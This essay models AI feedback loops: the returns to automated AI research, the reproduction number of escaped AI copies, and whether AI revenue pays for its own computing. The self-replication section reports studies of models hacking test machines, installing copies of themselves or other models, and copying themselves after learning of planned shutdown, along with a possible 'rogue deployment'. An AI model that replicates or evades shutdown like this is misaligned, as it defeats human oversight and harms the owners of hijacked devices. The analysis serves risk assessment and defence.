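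Neither figure deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate dropped to 0.89, just below one, the value that separates easy from poor replacement. The lower estimate is even less reliable because the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they use for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

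Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would probably lower r, but they expect AI researchers to work around much of the problem. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

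Small experiments may help less than this suggests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that runs experiments at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. If the ratio stays at a thousand, research gets a single boost and the condition for an explosion does not change. To change the condition, the ratio has to keep growing as AI improves. More efficient experiments raise a similar difficulty, because a laboratory that uses better algorithms to build more powerful models also increases the computing power its full-size experiments need. The disagreement therefore depends on whether ideas that work in small models keep working in the most powerful ones, which the data on wages and computing prices can't show.

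Past progress may also have depended on computing power in a way that r does not capture. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, capability might equal training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 would double capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would do nothing. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computing power were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

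A shortage of good training data can also weaken the loop, by reducing how much better algorithms improve capability. Shortages of human judgement or experiments act at a different point, where capability speeds up discovery. Researchers disagree about how serious the data problem is. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that finds most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, and an essay by Beren Millidge that argues most of it comes from better data. It seems that a company can remove poor text from a training set only once. But AI systems might help create new practice tasks for training, and then the supply of data would grow with the loop.

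None of these bottlenecks is certain to hold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. In the project example, that would mean AI starting to shorten the experiments before they take up nearly all of the project's time.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

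An AI system could be very good at improving algorithms but mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate.

Broad capabilities might not accelerate even when algorithmic progress does. That depends on how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose E is 1.2, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. If each 1 percent rise in efficiency also weakens that effect by 0.3 percent, the corresponding total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows.

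Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration, if it comes, to start in work that is easy to check, such as software, mathematics and games. A computer can check at once whether a program runs faster, but no quick test shows whether a hospital has a good plan for the next ten years. They add that the acceleration might spread to other kinds of work, since a system built to optimise algorithms might find one that lets models learn that work from far fewer examples.

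The threshold is harder to interpret as a natural break because the research loop could cross it with little effect on most of the economy. The harm or benefit would then depend on how far the narrow gains spread.

### A head start that multiplies

The reproduction number with which Burtsev tests whether a small improvement compounds or fades is

R = χa/σ.

He measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. Suppose an improvement cuts that cost by one percent:

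- The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which the improvement would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got lost on the way.
- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of this gain that survives checking, testing and training and reaches the next AI system. It lies between zero and one.
- The frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which the improvement makes further progress less productive, because it uses up one of the easier discoveries.

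If a is 2, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, the improvement adds 0.8 percent to research productivity and takes away 1 percent, so R is 0.8. If χ rises to 0.6, the improvement adds 1.2 percent and R is 1.2.

If one of two otherwise identical laboratories starts 1 percent ahead, its percentage growth rate is about 0.2 percent lower than its rival's when R is 0.8, and about 0.2 percent higher when R is 1.2.

Jones's equation can be written in the same terms. When AI does all the research, a one percent rise in efficiency adds one percent to research labour, which raises output by λ percent, so χa equals λ. The same rise makes further research harder, which reduces the percentage growth rate by β percent, so σ equals β. R is then λ/β, which is r, so the two thresholds are the same in this simple case, where better software helps research immediately.

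In the worked example, at r = 1.3, a lead of 1 percent becomes 1.23 percent by the time the other laboratory has doubled its efficiency, and 2.8 percent after five doublings. At r = 0.7, it falls to 0.81 percent and then to 0.35 percent. Each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before at r = 1.3, and 1.23 times as long at r = 0.7. The leader always stays the same number of days ahead, so its percentage lead grows when progress is speeding up and shrinks when it is slowing down.

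Burtsev's χ also reflects how well an organisation uses the research its AI systems produce, which r leaves out. He notes that a highly autonomous research process can have a low χ if much of its output fails evaluation, while a laboratory full of people can have a high one if they check and adopt good results efficiently. A company could therefore raise R above one without building a more capable model, by wasting less of the useful work its AI systems already do.

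## How close is AI research to that point?

The gain of the research loop is the return to research, r, multiplied by the pass-through from algorithmic efficiency to research effort. Researchers have estimated r several times, mostly from software that people wrote with little help from AI. The only estimate of the pass-through is a rough calculation that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026. The evidence so far puts the gain below one, but r is uncertain enough that some plausible values would put the gain above one.

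### Estimates from older software

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each change they adopt raises the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. Extra computing time also raises the rating, so each improvement can be converted into an equivalent increase in computing time. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, measures progress in these equivalent increases and effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly more than one standard error below one, so the chess data are only weak evidence against acceleration.

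Epoch AI also estimated r for four other kinds of software, where the only measure of progress was an average rate of improvement over several years. It began with a wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that rate and a count of the people publishing in the field.

| Software | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Playing a game | 0.83 |
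| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Solving a problem | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training a model | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Use of training examples | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Solving a problem | 3.5 |

The other four estimates are all above one, but none is statistically distinguishable from it. The range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. The loop accelerates when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but two of the four estimates measure something else. The image-recognition estimate measures how much computing it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how many examples a model needs. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight because its data is better. Even 0.83 is high compared with the wider economy, for which economists have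 found an r of about 0.3.

Eth and Davidson start from the image-recognition figure but argue that it is too low for modern AI, because efficient training also makes models more capable and researchers improve models further after the main training run. Each of these effects might double r, so they guess that it currently lies between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because they are considering a case in which the supply of chips stops growing.

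Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make the corrections one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Correction | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Double it | Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add 45 percent | Researchers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
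| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Cut by 44 percent | Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Cut by 30 percent | Returns worsen between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

They allow r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. About 58 percent of it then lies above one, which gives their estimate of roughly 60 percent that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump from full automation. (They also give about 60 percent to a separate claim, that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.) The estimate for continued acceleration therefore adds no evidence beyond the central guess and the width of the range, both of which are matters of judgement.

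Small changes to the corrections move the answer across the threshold. The doubling for more capable models is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of 1.02, and 2.5 gives 1.5.

### How much of the progress came from computing power?

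The cut for computing power is harder to defend. Computing power grew along with the number of AI researchers, so an estimate that counts only researchers attributes all the progress to them. If both grew at the same rate and contributed equally, the researchers' thinking would account for half of r. This correction should then take r from 4 to 2, and the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8.

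Davidson and Houlden make a smaller cut because they think the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest models. Those models grew along with companies' computing power, so a company could not run many more of these experiments than before. If they are right, extra computing power explains less of the progress and the researchers' work explains most of it.

But if useful experiments grow with the largest models, as this argument for a high r assumes, computing power may also be a tighter bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu made the same assumption in one of their two models, and that was the model in which they found almost no scope for replacing experiments with thinking. If that finding is right, AI researchers would end up waiting for experiments even with r above one. The estimate was close to zero, but its standard error of 0.42 on their more cautious calculation is too large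 to settle the matter.

Software progress could also accelerate a great deal even if thinking were a fairly poor replacement for experiments. Under one common assumption about how well one replaces the other, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. That assumption corresponds to 0.83 on the scale Whitfill and Wu used, where values below one mean poor replacement. If the value were 0.5, and thinking and experiments had equal weight, the limit would be two times. Acceleration would eventually stop in both cases, but it could continue for a long time at 0.83 and hardly at all at 0.5.

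### How fast is AI software improving?

When progress is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume research effort triples each year, because leading AI companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, r is one.

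Efficiency may be growing much faster than that. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the evidence and guesses that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With research effort tripling, a tenfold improvement gives an r of 2.1, a twofold one gives 0.63 and a fiftyfold one gives 3.6. Ho's uncertainty about this one quantity therefore leaves open whether r is above or below one.

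The interval is wide because the data are poor. AI companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, and models soon score so highly on any given test that it is no longer useful for comparing them over many years. Ho's earlier estimate assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

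Research effort is hard to measure too, because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network. Researchers developed these for image recognition, so a count of people working on language misses some of the effort behind language models. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimates.

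Some of the measured progress may also have depended on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained two language model designs, the older LSTM and the newer Transformer, at various scales. With 10^15 computing operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 3 × 10^16, it was 26 times as efficient, and extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. On this account, a few discoveries became more valuable each time companies built a larger model, so measured efficiency could rise quickly even if researchers were finding little new. If computing power stopped growing, that source of progress would end.

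According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found yearly rates of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. With research effort tripling, these rates correspond to r values of 0.37 and 0.83. But Gundlach and colleagues never trained a model with more than 10^18 operations, so the figures for the largest scale extrapolate the trend by a factor of 100,000. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better training data explain that more easily. He concludes that the recent evidence is mixed, since faster software progress raises r while dependence on larger training runs makes an explosion less likely.

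### What one more point of capability would have to do

The pass-through is the other half of the gain, and no one has measured it directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead work out how large it would have to be. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

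Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since either change doubles what a training run can achieve. They also take r to be one, in which case progress accelerates if research effort more than doubles each time efficiency doubles. So a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, which works out at about 15 percent per point. (The 15 percent is a continuous growth rate. Compounded one point at a time, it is nearly 17 percent.) In general, the required rise per point is

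1/(6.5 × r),

where 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic employees reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

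At 9 percent per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 48 percent instead of the required 100 percent. This is a pass-through of 0.56, and assuming r is one, the gain is also 0.56.

The result depends heavily on r:

| r | Rise in research productivity needed per index point | Total rise needed over 16 points | Gain if the actual rise was fourfold | Gain if it was twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
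| 0.7 | 22 percent | 34-fold | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 15 percent | 12-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 5.2-fold | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2.1 | 7 percent | 3.2-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The last row uses the r implied by Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress a year. If that guess is right and Anthropic's employees are four times as productive, the loop is already accelerating by itself. The gain exceeds one when r is above about 1.8 if productivity rises fourfold, or above about 3.6 if it rises twofold.

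Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 doesn't belong in this table because they had already doubled r to allow for more capable models, and applying the pass-through would count that benefit twice.

Even a gain below one can speed up research a lot. Suppose that people and computing power contribute a steady growth in research effort, and AI adds to it in proportion to its own improvement. Then

growth of A = r × (growth from people and computing + pass-through × growth of A).

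The feedback multiplies the growth rate of A by 1/(1 − gain), the amplification factor. At a gain of 0.56, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. An AI company's algorithmic progress could therefore more than double in speed while the loop was still subcritical, if the company's staff and computing power kept growing.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. If part of their benefit appears only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, doubling efficiency on fixed hardware adds fewer than 4.5 points. If it added half as many, the required rise per point would be about 31 percent.

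### How much faster does AI make the researchers?

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues call it "very likely" an overestimate. It comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, and their employer sells the product. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an outside organisation, put their gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold, though they were also judging themselves.

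A gain in an engineer's output can also produce a smaller gain in research. In a project that is half thinking and half experiments, making the thinking four times as fast speeds up the whole project only 1.6 times. Anthropic has run into a similar bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code there that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, especially when a machine can write as many as anyone wants.

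Anthropic estimates a speed-up much smaller than fourfold for its research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes an August 2026 risk report in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. A speed-up below twofold over the same 16 points is less than about 4 percent per point, which implies a gain below 0.28 if r is one. This estimate is also self-reported, and the company has a stake in it because a sustained doubling is one of the thresholds it watches for.

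Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads, and put the share at 26 percent in August 2026. The share alone doesn't determine how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. It would go faster still if Claude also helped with the work that people lead, and more slowly if people had to spend much of their time checking Claude's work.

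OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI models to write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the share itself, which must have started at one percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. OpenAI probably finds the models useful for research, given how much more it spent on them, but the spending doesn't show how much progress they produce. Because the spending adds to research effort, counting it could even lower the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation because they didn't know its share of research spending and thought that share was probably still small. Their figure for algorithmic progress also dates from 2024, before this spending rose sharply.

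Tests of the models have also given mixed results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such tests differ from the problems companies face when training large models.

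### The average and the latest step

A calculation over 16 points gives the average effect of a point, but the gain today depends on the effect of the next point. Suppose AI has made research twice as fast since February 2025. If the speed-up was spread evenly over the 16 points, it is about 4 percent per point. If it all came with the last four points, it is 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold when r is one.

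Some concentration of this kind is likely. It was unclear whether AI helped programmers in early 2025, but tests of research judgement and OpenAI's spending suggest that it became much more useful in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. They conclude that the loop is probably not accelerating by itself now, but do not rule out that it will soon.

The opposite is also possible, because AI systems may be making the easy improvements first. In a separate model, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, which gets harder once the easy-to-reach fruit is gone. If AI research works this way, a large effect per point in 2026 could shrink as the remaining problems get harder.

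Forecasters have mostly considered events other than the feedback loop becoming self-sustaining. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Heavy investment could triple the speed of growth with the gain still below one, and even if a system could build its successor, each improvement might be harder than the last.

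## When would AI copies spread faster than they are removed?

The reproduction number of a running AI copy, R, is the rate at which it starts new copies multiplied by its average lifetime. A copy's lifetime ends when someone shuts it down or it loses the machine it runs on. Suppose a copy escapes its developer's control, and each copy starts 0.4 new copies a month and lasts two months on average. R is then 0.8, and one escape leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, including the first. If copies last four months instead, R is 1.6, and because this is above 1, the population can keep growing without further escapes.

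These are averages, and chance matters a great deal while there are only a few copies. With a two-month lifetime, a copy starts successors at a rate of 0.4 a month and is removed at a rate of 0.5 a month. If both rates stay constant, the first copy is removed before it starts a successor in 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, of escapes. A few long chains of successors bring the average up to five copies.

A single copy's line can die out even when R is above one. Call the probability of this x. With a four-month lifetime, the removal rate is 0.25 a month, so the copy disappears before it starts a successor with probability 0.25/0.65, and starts one first with probability 0.4/0.65. Once there are two copies, the whole line ends only if both of their lines end, which has probability x². This gives

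x = 0.25/0.65 + (0.4/0.65) × x².

The two solutions are x = 1 and x = 0.25/0.4 = 1/R, and the second is the right one whenever R is above one. At R = 1.6, the line from a single escaped copy dies out 62.5 percent of the time. If five copies escape separately, all five lines die out only about 10 percent of the time. One failed escape is therefore weak evidence that R is below one.

### What a test can measure

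Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe the growth of such a population with three quantities. An attempt to add copies succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ (kappa) copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members in the time one attempt takes. It grows if κq exceeds μ, so

R = κq/μ.

The rate of 0.4 new copies a month could come from each copy making one attempt a month, with a one-in-five chance of adding two copies. If each copy is lost at a rate of 0.5 a month, it lasts two months on average, and R is again 2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8.

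Crawley and Tanaka count only running systems that can help add more. This excludes weights stored on a disk and new installations that can't take part in the next attempt.

Published tests mostly measure something like q, under conditions the researchers chose. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 32 AI systems could make a separate, working copy of themselves on a device they could already reach. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. The researchers mainly used models with published weights, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's servers. They ran the trials in virtual machines on one server, so no system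 had to pay for a computer or keep control of it afterwards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the component skills of self-replication separately in *RepliBench*. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

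The institute still thought those models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running, the skill that most affects how long a copy lasts. A replicating system also has to complete all the steps in sequence. With four independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. So the institute treats failure on the components as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

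Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It told the models to replicate and directed them to computers with deliberate security flaws, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. A year earlier, Anthropic's models had succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and OpenAI's in none.

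But Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, a family of Alibaba models with published weights, rather than copies of itself. Qwen would have to make any further copies, and the Qwen models that Palisade tested succeeded in between 6 and 33 percent of attempts. R depends on what these later generations can do, and the 81 percent describes only the first.

In Anthropic's experiments, too, the model that did the spreading was much larger than the models it installed. Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The strongest result came from GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights. It reached all eight machines on a simplified test network in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth, according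 to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the eight machines were too small for it, and it installed a model with only about 8 billion weights on each machine it reached. Models small enough for cheap devices can do many of the individual steps but still make mistakes when doing them all in order. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

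In June 2026, a University of Toronto team tested a program that carries its own small model. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that it reached an average of 20.4 out of 33 machines in seven-day runs on an isolated network with common security weaknesses. This test is closer to a spreading population than a single copying task is. But some machines were too weak to run the model, so the number of machines reached may not equal the number of copies. The count also doesn't show how long copies would survive if people were removing them.

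### Why a success rate doesn't settle R

The table shows R for three success rates that Palisade reported, assuming that each success adds one copy and that later copies are as capable as the first. The removal figures are hypothetical.

| Success rate per attempt | R if 3 percent of copies disappear per attempt | R if 30 percent do | R if 90 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
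| 33 percent | 11 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 81 percent | 27 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The rise in success rate from 6 to 81 percent multiplies R by 13.5 if nothing else changes, so it is important evidence that R is rising. It can't show whether R is above one, because a system that succeeds 6 percent of the time can still spread if almost nobody removes its copies, and one that succeeds 81 percent of the time dies out if removal is quick enough.

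How fast copies spread depends as much on how often they can attempt to copy themselves as on how often they succeed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which a Qwen model moved between machines in four countries, averaging about 50 minutes per successful copy. At that pace, a copy that lasted a day would have about 29 successors. But the researchers had supplied the machines with security flaws. Outside a test, a copy has to find suitable machines or pay for them, and the search could take much longer than the copying.

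Few machines are suitable for running large models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that a leading model acting on its own initiative would first have to obtain or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised hardware to run them. Cheap hardware is easier to find but slow. Anthropic's researchers ran a model with about 25 billion weights on 15 television boxes costing around $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If setting up a successor took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which is only a guess, the 15 boxes would need about three days.

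Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a population to double over days rather than minutes. Slow copying gives defenders more time. If a copy needs five days to start a successor, R stays below one as long as copies last less than five days on average. If it needs 50 minutes, defenders have to remove copies in less than 50 minutes on average to keep R below one.

Spreading in the real world is also a longer task than copying once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR, estimates that it requires the ability to do tasks that take a person weeks. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. Models can now do much longer tasks, so that comparison is largely out of date.

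A model must also do these things without a person telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts at replication when it published its trends report. Pan and colleagues did see some systems copy themselves without an explicit instruction after learning, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. More recently, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This makes a first escape more plausible, but whether the escaped agents would then multiply depends on how many successors they start before they lose their machines.

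### What defenders can change

R, the average number of new copies each copy starts before it is removed, depends on both the model and its surroundings. Computer owners who repair security flaws lower the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and owners who notice intrusions sooner shorten each copy's lifetime. R is the product of this rate and the lifetime, so modest cuts to both compound. If defenders reduce each by a quarter, R falls from 1.6 to 0.9.

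An average over the whole internet can therefore mislead. Suppose R is 0.5 on well-run networks and 1.3 on neglected ones, and copies mostly spread within the kind of network where they started. The average is 0.9, but the population on the neglected networks still grows. Household devices are a worrying case. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on the Anthropic study, mentions that Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, has infected more than two million household devices, mostly Android television boxes.

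Copying faster doesn't necessarily raise R, because it also makes copies easier to notice. If a copy doubles its rate from 0.4 to 0.8 successors a month but, as a result, lasts one month instead of four, R falls from 1.6 to 0.8. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers argue that this trade-off favours defenders because each new copy requires sending gigabytes of data to a device that doesn't normally receive them.

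Copies could also improve without any change to their weights. 24 Chasa reports that when Anthropic's researchers gave new copies records of what earlier ones had done, their success rate on the tasks rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent. If every other quantity stayed fixed, an improvement of that size would raise an R of 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.5. The other quantities are unlikely to stay fixed, however, because defenders can also learn from earlier copies.

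Cybersecurity experts disagree about how much of this is new. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that older malicious software spread across many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI could take over that work, which would raise the rate of new copies in R, mainly by removing the wait for human programmers. Defenders who also use AI could shorten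 the copies' lifetime.

### When copies work together

So far we have assumed that each copy's chance of success doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka also consider copies that share what they find. Each copy's chance of success then increases with the number of copies, and so does R.

In their example, 16 cooperating copies succeed in 10 percent of attempts, but the population needs a 20 percent success rate to replace its losses. R is therefore 0.5 and the population shrinks. Each time the population doubles, the chance of failure falls to about 97.6 percent of what it was. Reducing it from 90 to 80 percent takes nearly five doublings, to about 463 copies. A population of the same model therefore dies out below that size and grows above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups than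 alone.

The break then comes at a certain number of copies rather than a certain level of skill, though that number depends strongly on skill. If 16 copies succeeded 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 463 copies to about 90. Several hundred copies escaping at once could be harmful even if a single escaped copy would not be. A company that tested only 16 copies would see a shrinking population and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI's published tests of cooperation on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, yet the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. With the numbers in their example, R at 10,000 copies would be 1.4.

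Those numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that existing systems are near such a threshold. Their strongest evidence for the benefits of cooperation comes from other tasks, including an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose steadily each time the number of agents doubled, up to 1,024. Their model also assumes that the chance of removal doesn't rise with population size. It probably would, since 463 hijacked machines attract more attention than 16. If the larger population lost copies 25 percent faster, R at 463 would be 0.8, and the threshold would be much higher.

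### Copies that people start

People can keep a population of AI copies going even when R is below one. Suppose criminals launch 100 copies a month, and each copy starts 0.4 successors a month and lasts two months. The population settles at 1,000, when the copies start 400 successors a month, the criminals add 100, and defenders remove 500. Without self-replication, the same launches would sustain only 200 copies. Self-replication therefore multiplies the population by five, just as it turns a single escape into five copies in total, so the copies could do a good deal of harm even with R at 0.8.

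Such launches are easiest with models whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Several of the experts who spoke to Live Science worry more about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks than about models that spread by their own choice.

Whether these people count as outside input depends on why they launch copies. Someone who starts 100 copies every month regardless of how the existing ones perform is outside the loop. Someone who launches more because the existing ones are useful or profitable is part of it. If each copy starts 0.8 successors by itself, and its operator starts another 0.3 because of its results, the combined gain is 1.1 and the population grows even though the model's own R is below one. A company that starts more copies of a chatbot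 because more customers are paying for it is part of the same kind of loop, and those copies don't need to be able to replicate themselves.

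## When does AI pay for its own computing?

A company that sells access to an AI model can use its customers' payments to buy more computing, run more copies of the model and sell more access. The gain of this loop is the amount of money that each dollar spent on computing brings back to buy more computing.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing in a year, earns $150 million from customers, and pays $90 million for staff, marketing and everything else. That leaves $60 million for next year's computing, a gain of 0.6. If investors add $100 million every year, yearly spending on computing rises until it settles at $250 million, 2.5 times what investors add each year. If they then stop, spending falls to $150 million, then $90 million, then $54 million. With a gain of 1.1, $100 million of computing would become $110 million and then $121 million without any investors, and would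 double in a little over seven years.

This company earns $1.50 for each dollar of computing, yet its gain is well below one because most of the revenue goes elsewhere. AI companies like to publish the higher number. The gain is

(revenue − costs other than computing)/computing costs.

Operating profit is revenue minus all costs, so this is the same as

1 + operating profit/computing costs.

If a company puts everything it has left back into computing, its gain passes one exactly when it breaks even.

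### Running a model and building the next one

A company can earn far more from a model than it costs to run and still lose money, because it is also paying to train the next model. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell Claude reduce that to 66 cents.

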